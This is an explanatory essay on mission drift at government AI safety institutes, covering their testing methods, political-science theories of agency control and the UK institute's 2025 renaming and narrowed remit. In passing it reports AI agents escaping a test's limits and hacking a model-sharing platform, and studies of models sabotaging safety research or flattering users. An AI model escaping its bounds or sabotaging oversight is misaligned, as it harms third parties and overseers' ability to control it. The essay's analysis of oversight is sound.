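# Mission drift in government AI safety bodies: how safety mandates turn toward security and competitiveness

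## What AI safety institutes do and what counts as mission drift

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain launched the first in November 2023, and the United States announced a second that month. A year later, in *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung counted ten worldwide. Some have since taken new names, concentrated on national security or received orders to help domestic AI companies compete. Mission drift is a lasting shift in a body's actual work or priorities away from its founding purpose. Whether these changes qualify depends first on what that purpose was.

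AI safety institutes began in Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to study the most capable AI models, and in September it renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" being the field's word for the most advanced current systems. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a more permanent successor on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. This successor, the AI Safety Institute (the UK institute), opened on 2 November, the second day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK institute later reported that companies at the summit had agreed that governments should test their models before release. The United States announced its own institute (the US centre) that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding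 the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the three together as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, no general responsibility for AI policy and no regulatory powers. The British taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in public services and building up British capabilities. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that this work stayed in the ministry, so the UK institute began without its predecessor's job of promoting AI.

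### How the testing works

The UK institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The paper named four areas for early tests: dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with dangerous biology and chemistry; societal impacts, including manipulation, biased outputs and discrimination; safeguards, the protections that make a model refuse harmful requests; and loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them.

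Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, in which a government body examines a model before its developer releases it. The developer grants access under a voluntary agreement. In the United States, developers often provide a version with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US centre's parent body. This lets testers see what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its refusals.

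From there the work moves from quick, automated methods to slower ones that need more staff time. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the sequence that the UK institute piloted in its first year. Automated tests come first. Some are sets of questions, which a second language model grades against rubrics from human experts. Others are exercises in which the model has to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag". A light round of these tests takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If a model scores worryingly higher than earlier ones, staff spend a further week or two drawing out its best performance by hand and devising new attacks on its safeguards. For the largest jumps, specialists try to get harmful help from the model, which is known as red-teaming. The institute may also run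 a human uplift study, in which volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and researchers compare those who have the AI system with those who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. This last stage can take several weeks, which can be hard to fit in before a company's planned launch.

The institutes' tests measure what a model can do. In one early exercise, the AI Safety Institute (2024) put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A high score is fairly good evidence that a model can do something, but a low score is weaker evidence that it cannot, because a better prompt, extra training or a new software tool may bring out an ability that the testers missed. For this reason the UK institute has never declared a model safe. Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology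 officer, said that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'". They counted 16 models tested in the first year. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were not yet public.

### Why most institutes advise and do not regulate

An institute that finds something alarming can tell the developer and its own government, but it usually cannot stop the release. The British institute's founding paper says that it "is not a regulator" and has no responsibility for release decisions. One reason is that the science of testing is young, and a regulator that licensed models on such evidence would be claiming to know more than anyone does. Ministers also wanted to understand the technology before they wrote rules for it, and they expected the institute's findings to inform regulation that other bodies would carry out. Finally, a power to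 compel companies would have needed legislation, whereas a research body inside a ministry could start work within weeks. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act as well as testing models.

This arrangement leaves institutes dependent on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute still has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute lost its early access for 17 days, although its mandate had not changed.

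### Safety, security and competitiveness

Governments ask these bodies to serve three aims, in varying proportions. Safety means reducing harm from AI to people in general, including accidents, social harms and loss of control. Security means protecting the state and public from hostile or criminal use of AI and from foreign AI systems. Competitiveness means helping domestic AI firms grow or helping the country lead its rivals.

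The US centre's current mandate explicitly includes security and competitiveness aims. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help secure US dominance of international standards. The British founding paper was milder, but it also placed security in scope alongside safety and expected safer AI to speed up adoption at home. Finding security or growth in a mandate is therefore poor evidence that a body has left its original purpose. Mission drift depends on how much of the work each aim governs and which takes priority when they conflict.

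The aims of safety, security and competitiveness often do not conflict. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. This is a safety concern because people would die, and a security concern because a terrorist or hostile state could use it. Even an official who cares only about the domestic industry has little to gain from a product with that reputation. Biological misuse accordingly appears in both the UK institute's first test plans and the US centre's present mandate. A body would work on biological weapons under any of the three aims, so its continued work on them is very weak evidence about whether its mission has drifted. Better evidence comes from cases where the aims conflict.

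Software that sorts job applications could mark down applicants from poorer families. The UK institute ran a test close to this in its first months. When a language model was told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, it recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time and as a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13% and 74%. The safety aim covers this kind of bias because it harms people in general. A body with only a security aim has no reason to look for it, since it involves no attacker or foreign system, and a body charged with promoting domestic software has some reason to avoid looking for it.

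Loss of control of a domestic firm's model is a harder case. In July 2026 several agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) from the American company OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The chair of the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the episode in a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. No foreign government or criminal gang had directed the agents. Under a narrow reading of the security aim, such an event counts only once it looks like a cyberattack, by which time control has already been lost. The US centre's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. The list is not exhaustive, and after July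 2026 one could argue that loss of control is demonstrable too, but nobody can demonstrate its severe forms in advance.

Suppose testers find a serious flaw in a model two weeks before its launch, and the developer is a national champion, a company whose success the government treats as a national interest. Safety would be a reason to delay the launch, while competitiveness would be a reason to go ahead, particularly if a foreign rival is about to launch. Security could be a reason for either, because criminals might exploit the flaw but officials may also fear falling behind an adversary. The institute cannot order a delay, so the conflict would instead affect how bluntly the testers describe the flaw to the company, whether they inform ministers and whether they ever publish their findings.

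### What mission drift is, and what it is not

A change counts as drift only if it lasts, shows in the body's actual work or priorities, and departs from the body's own founding purpose. An institute that spends a few months on a wave of cyberattacks and then returns to its programme has not drifted. Because founding purposes differ, the same activity can be drift at one body and routine at another. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* observes that the EU AI Office and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre have wider remits than most and must balance safety with innovation and adoption. Spending time on innovation is therefore not enough to count as drift for either of them.

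Mission creep, unlike drift, is the addition of tasks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the UK institute to help build a British industry in AI assurance, which checks AI systems on behalf of those who buy or use them. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the institute's present remit and would take "a conscious political decision". If the institute accepted the task and did as much safety research as before, that would be creep without drift. If its engineers left that research to write procurement standards for British firms, it would be both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the technical staff. With a fixed number of specialists, creep can turn into drift without anyone intending it.

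Capture happens when an industry causes a lasting shift in the government body that deals with it, toward the industry's interests and at the public's expense. It is one possible cause of drift, but a president who wants faster growth can produce the same shift in an institute's work without any company lobbying for it.

Mission drift is a change in the work a body does, while an open change of policy is a decision that a minister or legislature announces, explains and answers for. Either can occur without the other, since staff may carry on much as before under a new mission statement, or abandon a line of research that their mission statement still promises. When a government announces a new purpose and the work changes to match, the body has moved away from its founding purpose with full political authority. That may be legitimate, and voters may want it, but it leaves open who, if anyone,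 now does the work the body has given up.

### Five observable signs

Outsiders can look for drift in an institute's stated mandate, the share of its work devoted to each risk area, its money and staff, its freedom to publish, and who can overrule its head.

An institute's stated mandate is the easiest sign of mission drift to check, but also the least reliable. In November 2024 the UK institute's mission was to equip governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says on its home page that its mission is to equip them with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The new wording may or may not reflect a retreat from safety. The Centre for Future Generations cautions that some institutes' stated goals may differ from their visible actions.

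The share of work by risk area comes closer to the definition of drift because it concerns what staff do. Publications are the usual evidence. In late April 2026, the AI Security Institute published studies of sycophancy (chatbots' tendency to agree with users) and of whether models would sabotage safety research. At about the same time, it published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Such a list shows that work beyond security continues, but not how many people worked on each item, and it leaves out anything the institute reported only to ministers.

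Budget and staff totals show how much a government commits to a safety body, but they can hide a change in its direction. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from two dozen researchers in February 2024. The US centre had $10 million in 2024 and has $10 million a year now, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although its mandate changed a good deal over those two years. A breakdown of spending by type of risk would reveal more, but governments seldom publish one.

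AI safety institutes have had limits on what they can publish from the beginning. The UK institute said in 2024 that it would release only a selection of its results and would hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a chemical weapon would be dangerous. But a change in practice could be a sign of mission drift. The US centre stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

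Who can overrule an institute's head depends on both formal rank and informal habit. The UK's AI Security Institute began inside the technology ministry and is now, according to its page on the government website, part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The US centre sits in the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could mute the centre's findings, while others expect that closeness to the president will bring it more influence and perhaps more money. A strong superior or a publication ban indicates how easily drift could happen and how long outsiders might take to notice, but neither is in itself evidence of drift.

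A change of name is not among these signs because it proves little alone. The British body had three names in 2023, and the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* found the same purpose behind all of them. Singapore did the reverse by giving new work, AI safety, to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre. The UK institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, and its list of example research areas still includes alignment and control, though not bias. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked it to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The institute wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that this remained highly uncertain, according to The Straits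 Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A body with "security" in its name was therefore still warning about loss of control, a central part of the safety aim. But the prime minister wanted the public to read this letter, so it is weaker evidence of what the institute could publish against his wishes.

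## How new political leaders change what an agency does

Most of an agency's staff stay when its elected leaders change. Political scientists usually treat the relationship between leaders and staff as a principal–agent problem, in which a principal depends on an agent for work that takes the agent effort and that the principal cannot fully check. For example, a minister is a principal when she asks an AI safety institute whether a new model could help a terrorist. She cannot repeat the tests herself, and she may struggle to tell whether the institute's report is careful.

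Politicians can investigate an agency through hearings and budget reviews, but waiting for complaints from a programme's intended beneficiaries takes less of their time and their staff's. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) describes such complaints as "fire alarms". They probably work less well for AI safety institutes. Much of the testing is confidential, and its intended beneficiaries are the general public, who have no way of knowing that testers have dropped a line of research. AI companies know what an institute asks of them, so a minister is more likely to hear from a company that finds the testing too strict than from a citizen who would find it too lax.

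Mission drift often involves staff obeying their superiors, whereas most research on principals and agents concerns staff who depart from their superiors' wishes. When a new president or minister wants something different from what the founders wanted, the new leader sees staff who carry on with the founding purpose as disobedient. McCubbins and colleagues avoid the ambiguity about whom staff should obey by treating the coalition that passed the original law as the principal. But voters may since have voted that coalition out, and its successors also have a claim to obedience.

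### The levers

Appointing a new leader is often the quickest way to change an agency. In November 2017 President Trump made Mick Mulvaney acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, although Mulvaney had advocated abolishing it when he was in Congress. *Reconsidering the Politics-Administration Divide* (Krause and Lewis, 2024) describes how Mulvaney read the bureau's unchanged statute more narrowly, and how critics soon complained of abandoned investigations, closed offices and halted data collection.

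Political appointments can also make an agency harder to control, according to Lewis (2009), because presidents give many of them to supporters as rewards. His example is the Federal Emergency Management Agency, where he argues that having many appointees in management made the agency less competent and less responsive. Appointees may also leave before they have changed much. In the first 18 months of Trump's second term, 27 Senate-confirmed officials resigned, compared with 11 in the same period of his first, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s second administration experiences highest turnover in recent history*.

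Budgets determine how much an agency can do and, if the money comes with conditions, what it can do. In the United States, Congress largely controls agency budgets and often leaves them roughly unchanged. Krause and Lewis note that Trump proposed cutting the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) budget by 31% in his first term and that Congress largely ignored him. Congress can also restrict specific work by attaching a rider to a spending bill that forbids an agency to spend money on a particular case or investigation. For a small AI institute, the most important decisions may be ones that no legislature votes on, such as moving six engineers from one project to another.

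A reorganisation may put an agency under a different superior, merge its units or change the terms on which its staff work. In 1970 Congress moved air pollution control from the Public Health Service to the new EPA, where the same work was done among different colleagues and under a different chief. Changes to employment terms can affect staff further down the hierarchy. In 2025 Trump created Schedule Policy/Career, a category that makes career officials who influence policy easier to dismiss. American University (2026) points out that the order makes failure to "faithfully implement administration policies" a ground for dismissal.

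Agencies have to complete certain procedures before they act. A US regulator typically has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and courts may later review whether the evidence supports the result. The delay gives politicians time to intervene before a decision takes effect. Procedures also affect whose evidence counts. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it, but the government has to prove that many chemicals are dangerous before banning them, which puts chemical companies in a stronger position. Agencies can also use procedures to their own advantage. The Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy* describes Rachel Potter's finding that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and allow less time for comment. An AI safety institute that writes no rules avoids most of these requirements but also loses their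 protection. Its main procedures are internal, such as who has to approve a report before publication, and a new head can usually rewrite them without telling anyone outside.

Reporting lines determine who sees an agency's work early enough to stop it. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush sent draft regulations through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the White House budget office. Lazer, in *Regulatory Review*, calls the office one of their key instruments for limiting regulation. Agencies kept their statutes and most of their staff, but somebody close to the president could now hold up their regulations. An AI institute's test results could be held up in the same way if they had to pass through an office concerned with economic growth.

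### An illustration: the cost of overruling an agency

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these levers interact. Policy runs from 0 (safety) to 10 (competitiveness). The agency prefers 3 and its new principal prefers 8. The variable c represents the burden on the principal of overruling the agency, in time, political favours and bad publicity. She overrules the agency's choice, x, only if (x − 8)² is greater than c, and in that case policy moves to 8.

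The agency is safe as long as it stays within √c points of 8, so when c is below 25 its best choice is to move to 8 − √c. If c = 4, it has to move to 6, and if c = 16, it has to move only to 4. At c = 25 it doesn't have to move at all. Insulation, meaning rules that make it difficult or slow for a political principal to redirect an agency, raises c.

In this model, the principal never overrules the agency, because the agency moves just far enough that overruling it would not benefit her. Political leaders can therefore have a great deal of influence without any vetoes or public quarrels. The first few units of insulation also have the largest effect. Raising c from 0 to 4 keeps policy two points further from 8, but the next two points require raising c by another 12.

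An agency that does not know c will tend to be cautious. Suppose it thinks that 4 and 16 are equally likely, and that its loss is also a squared distance, measured from 3. Choosing 6 is safe either way and gives it a loss of 9. Choosing 4 gives it a loss of 1 if c is 16, but if c is 4 the principal imposes 8 and the loss is 25, so the average loss is 13. The agency therefore chooses 6, as it would if it knew that its protection was weak. A new institute whose powers nobody has yet tested is in roughly this position.

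The model also shows that making decisions hard to reverse provides little insulation if the person who makes them can easily be replaced. If the principal can install a head who prefers 7 and whom the staff obey, policy goes to 7 whenever c is at least 1, even if c is 16 or 25.

Part of c comes from other politicians. In a model by McCubbins and colleagues, the House, the Senate and the president each have a favourite policy, and a new law needs the consent of all three. If an agency shifts policy to another point within the triangle formed by their favourites, at least one of them prefers the new policy to the original bargain and will block attempts to restore it. A president can get round this deadlock by dismissing agency heads and issuing executive orders, which don't require the agreement of Congress. The deadlock then protects the change he has made, because members of Congress who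 want the old policy back need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### How much agencies' work has changed

The best-known test of the tools politicians use to control agencies is Wood and Waterman's *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991). They followed seven US agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican who wanted less regulation. They tracked each agency's outputs over time and looked for changes after politicians used one of these tools. All seven agencies' outputs changed in response, and political appointments had a greater effect than budgets, legislation, signals from Congress or reorganisations.

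The model predicts this if a new head changes the agency's own preference. But seven agencies around one change of government is a small sample, and the method works only for countable outputs. Counting reports would miss the shift if an AI institute replaced its research on loss of control with research on cyberattacks and published just as many.

An earlier study by Wood complicates the result. It used monthly figures for the EPA's clean air monitoring and enforcement from 1977 to 1985. According to a summary on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' reading notes, activity jumped when Reagan took office, apparently because staff wanted to get as much done as possible before he stopped them. Activity stayed high for several months even though Reagan had replaced the agency's head and its air pollution chief with opponents of regulation. It fell only when the 1982 budget took effect,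 nearly a year into his term, with deep cuts that Congress had approved. In March 1983 the agency's head resigned under congressional investigation. Enforcement immediately returned to its 1980 level and kept rising.

Wood concluded that EPA staff had pushed back, and that they gave way most when the president and Congress agreed. His evidence cannot show whether the money or the agreement mattered more, because both came at the same time. When he combined his monthly figures into annual ones, the EPA appeared to have obeyed without resistance. Anyone who judges an AI institute by its annual reports could miss staff resistance in the same way.

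Krause and Lewis also find a delay. They compared estimates of how competently 139 federal agencies did their legally required work between 2002 and 2022. Agencies whose goals clashed with the president's did worse than those whose goals matched, but the gap appeared only after the president's first year and then widened. Krause and Lewis attribute the delay to the time it takes to install appointees and change budgets and laws. The study is correlational, and it measures the quality of agencies' work, not its direction. Still, it suggests that a leader who wants to turn a safety institute toward competitiveness may for some time get an institute that is worse at its job.

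### What the main theories predict for a young AI body

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, traces an agency's weakness to its original design. His central claim, made in 1989 and quoted in Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, is that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective". The groups that win a political fight know they may lose the next one, so they tie their new agency down with detailed rules that their opponents will find hard to undo, which also makes the agency clumsy. The losers usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for features that will make the agency fail, such as extra layers of review.

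The UK institute and the US centre were both created by executive decision, without a statute of their own. In Moe's terms, this gave opponents little chance to sabotage their design, but it also meant the founders could not bind their successors. If his theory is right, such bodies should start work quickly but also be redirected quickly when the leadership changes, and a later attempt to write one into law would give its opponents their first good chance to weaken it. In Britain even a statute would offer limited protection, since a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal what the last one passed.

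McCubbins and colleagues are more hopeful about design. Legislators cannot foresee every decision an agency will face, but they know which groups they want it to listen to. They can "stack the deck" in those groups' favour, as the article puts it, by giving them a formal place in the agency's procedures. The agency then stays close to the original bargain without Congress having to watch it. If the favoured groups change their minds, the agency changes with them, without a new law. A young AI body with no statute has no such bargain to preserve. If lawmakers did write a statute, under this theory its most important clauses would cover who receives test results, who can demand an investigation and who has to consent before the body drops a line of work.

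There is some evidence against deck-stacking. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the public comment process during a reform of what Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to help. A right to comment may be most useful to people facing a large, immediate loss, who in AI testing would probably be the companies.

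James Q. Wilson argues in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that the everyday work of an agency's staff depends heavily on their professional training, their colleagues and the problems they meet, and much less on the wording of the mandate. Over time, staff form a view of which tasks are central. If most of them share that view and believe in it, the agency has what Wilson calls a sense of mission. They will then do those tasks well with little supervision, but neglect or resist work that does not fit. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI away from drug cases for years because he feared they would corrupt his agents.

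On this view, an AI institute's first fifty hires matter more than its first mission statement. If they came to study loss of control, many will keep studying it under a minister who talks only about growth, perhaps under a different heading. The risk of drift rises when they leave, or when the institute grows so fast that newcomers from another background outnumber them. An institute only two years old may not have had time to form a culture.

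Daniel Carpenter, in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), explains why politicians sometimes defer to an agency they could legally overrule. He compared three American departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won considerable freedom to make policy, while the Interior Department did not. The two successful departments had shown that they could do things nobody else could, and they had a wide range of supporters, including farmers, professional associations, women's groups and members of both parties. This made them politically harder to overrule. In the model, a good reputation raises c without any change in the law.

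The agencies Carpenter studied took decades to earn this position. An AI safety institute could earn it faster if it became the only part of government that understood the most capable models, but secrecy would hamper it, because outsiders cannot admire work they never see. An institute admired mainly by ministers and intelligence officials might easily survive a change of government but have nobody to defend its research on bias.

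Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the search for allies can change an agency's purpose. Local interests were suspicious of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government set up in 1933 to develop a poor region, so the authority ran its farm programme through agricultural colleges and their allies in the main farmers' lobby. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders who might threaten it into its decision-making. The authority gained local support, but its partners favoured better-off farmers and opposed public ownership of the land around its reservoirs, and the authority adopted their views. Co-optation differs from capture as the economist George Stigler described it, because the agency invites the outsiders in, whereas in capture an industry seeks regulation that suits it. An AI institute could change in the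 same way as the authority if it gave security agencies a say in its research plans in return for their protection.

### What happens to the staff

Wilson's theory depends on whether staff who believe in the old purpose stay. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) found that most career officials stay when the president changes. The exceptions were concentrated among senior staff in agencies whose outlook differed from the president's. Political factors raised turnover in the senior civil service by an estimated 30.9% in some agencies during an administration's first three years. The study used records of 3.5 million employees from 1988 to 2011, according to the NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*.

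The second Trump administration put much more pressure on staff. In 2025 it froze hiring, offered employees paid leave in exchange for their resignation and weakened job protections. Fenizia and Makridis (2026), in *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce*, measured the effects with a quarterly Gallup survey. They compared federal employees with state and local government employees, who were not subject to the reforms and had been on a similar path before January 2025. Relative to that group, federal employees' job satisfaction had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations by the second quarter of 2025 and was still down by about 0.3 a year after the reforms began. The share of federal employees looking for another job rose by eight percentage points but soon fell back.

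Democrats and independents accounted for most of the lost satisfaction, while Republicans' answers hardly changed. Yet Fenizia and Makridis found no evidence that people of one party left at a higher rate than those of another, so many who disliked the new direction apparently stayed and were unhappy. This need not contradict the finding about senior officials, since the survey covers staff at all levels and only about five quarters after the reforms. It does make Wilson's prediction less comforting, because people can keep their sense of mission and still put less into the work. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu studied US procurement officers in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2021) and found that cost overruns were 8% above the average when the officer in charge was politically at odds with the president, which they attribute to lower morale.

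A young agency is more exposed than these averages suggest, because recent hires are on probation, typically for a year, and are easier to dismiss. The administration fired many probationary employees early in 2025. A court later ruled the firings illegal but did not order reinstatement for many of those affected. *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that probationary employees left the government at a higher rate than the workforce as a whole that year. At NIST, the US centre's parent body, more than 700 people left and the staff shrank by 17% (Zhang, 2026, *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*). Only about 80 of those who left took the resignation offer. An institute founded a year before an election may have few staff with full job protection when the new leaders arrive.

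### Where the theories disagree

Moe agrees with McCubbins and colleagues that politicians design agencies for political reasons. McCubbins and colleagues see the design as a bargain that protects everyone who took part, but Moe thinks this leaves out coercion. In *Power and Political Institutions*, he complains that theories of institutions dwell on voluntary exchange and give too little weight to power. A future AI safety statute would test the two views. If its opponents obtained clauses that made the body slow or dependent on their consent, and these clauses later stopped it from working, Moe would be right. If groups that care about safety used their formal rights to keep a line of research going under a hostile government, that would favour McCubbins and colleagues.

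The timing of a change can distinguish Wilson's account from a simple principal–agent one. Suppose a new head arrives in March and the founding staff stay until the following year. If the research programme shifts in April, the staff's sense of mission did little to prevent it, but if the programme shifts only as they leave, their culture had been preventing the change. Checking this requires monthly figures on how many people work on each type of risk.

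Wilson and Carpenter both expect some agencies to resist new political leaders, but Wilson attributes the resistance to committed staff and Carpenter attributes it to outside supporters. An institute with committed staff and few outside supporters would help test the two explanations. If its safety work survived a determined minister, that would support Wilson. If the minister easily redirected that institute but backed down at another agency after scientists, companies and legislators from several parties objected, Carpenter's theory would explain the difference better.

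Unlike the other explanations, Selznick's theory of co-optation does not require a new leader. It would be the most natural explanation if an institute's priorities began to shift soon after it gave a partner a board seat or a role in choosing projects, and before any election or change of minister. But a new government often changes an agency's head, name, budget and partners within a few months, and there are only about a dozen AI safety institutes to compare. Telling the theories apart would therefore require dated records of who left, which projects stopped and who approved the decision.

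## How the UK institute's remit was narrowed in 2025

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His ministry announced the same day that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle said its work "won't change". The institute has published enough since 2023 for outsiders to check most of that claim.

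### The founding remit

The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had £100 million in funding and took an early interest in national security. In its first 11 weeks it recruited an advisory board of security and machine-learning specialists, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the AI Security Institute's archive of posts. When the taskforce became an institute in November 2023, ministers gave it three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among governments, companies and the public.

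In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) defined AI safety very broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These included deliberate and accidental harms, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, and ranged from harm to one person to harm to the whole world. DSIT defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attackers. Under that definition, an institute for AI security would mainly guard models against theft and tampering. In 2025, however, Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the country from serious dangers that AI creates.

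The institute's original plan explicitly covered bias. In the UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. They hoped it would build, among other tools, a way to search a model's training data for bias.

### What ministers dropped, added and kept

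Ministers set out the new remit in Kyle's speech and in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The table compares the new remit with the founding paper.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Included | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Kept |
| Other crime | Not specified | Fraud and child sexual abuse added, with a new criminal misuse team |
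| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | Ruled out |
| Persuasion and psychological harm | Included | Not mentioned |
| Weaknesses in models' safeguards | Included | Kept |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept in the speech, absent from the press release |
| Security partners | Defence and security experts in general | Home Office (the interior ministry), the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre |
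| Economic growth | Safer AI expected to speed up adoption | A stated reason for the change |

Ministers narrowed the institute's remit by dropping bias from it. They also ruled out freedom of speech, but this removed nothing because the founding paper had never assigned that subject to the institute. The closest subjects in the paper were disinformation and trust in institutions.

The press release did not mention loss of control, which misled at least one reporter. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the "potential for AI running amok". But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic.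 Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Officials gave different accounts of how much had changed. In a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". By December the institute's interim director, Beaumont (2025), was describing a real change, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that "we've shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". Yet in *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a 2025 DSIT procurement notice issued under the new name, officials still described the institute's mission as minimising surprise to the UK and humanity. That wording did not reflect the change, while the press release exaggerated it.

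### The political setting

The renaming came days after an international AI summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing declaration. The British government objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Meyer concluded that Britain appeared to be aligning itself with President Trump.

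The government also had its own growth agenda. A month earlier it had accepted the recommendations in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which it had commissioned within days of winning the July 2024 election, four months before Trump's election. In Munich, Kyle linked growth to security by arguing that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. The press release also announced a partnership with the American AI company Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. A separate government unit for "sovereign AI" had negotiated the partnership, though Anthropic also promised to keep working with the institute.

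The timing is consistent with Meyer's explanation, but also with a government that wanted growth regardless of who was US president. Neither Meyer nor the critics he quoted produced evidence that Washington or Anthropic had asked for the change. The institute had no statutory basis, so Kyle did not need Parliament's consent. The change went through easily, as Terry Moe's theory of agency design would predict.

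### The critics and Hogarth's reply

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, made the most detailed objection. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted him warning that a "whole range of harms to people and society" might go unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and argued that neglecting such problems could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether anyone else in government would take over the work.

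Kyle wrote in his letter that his ministry was addressing bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination. But he did not say that either programme would test the most advanced models before their release. The institute had access to those models, and a scheme elsewhere in the ministry would not necessarily get it.

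Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, made a different complaint in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence, where the models' vulnerability to cyberattack could itself endanger national security. This is a weaker argument about the institute, because Kyle described the partnership's task as assessing what models can do in sensitive areas of science, and studying whether a model could help to make a nerve agent does not commit the armed forces to using that model.

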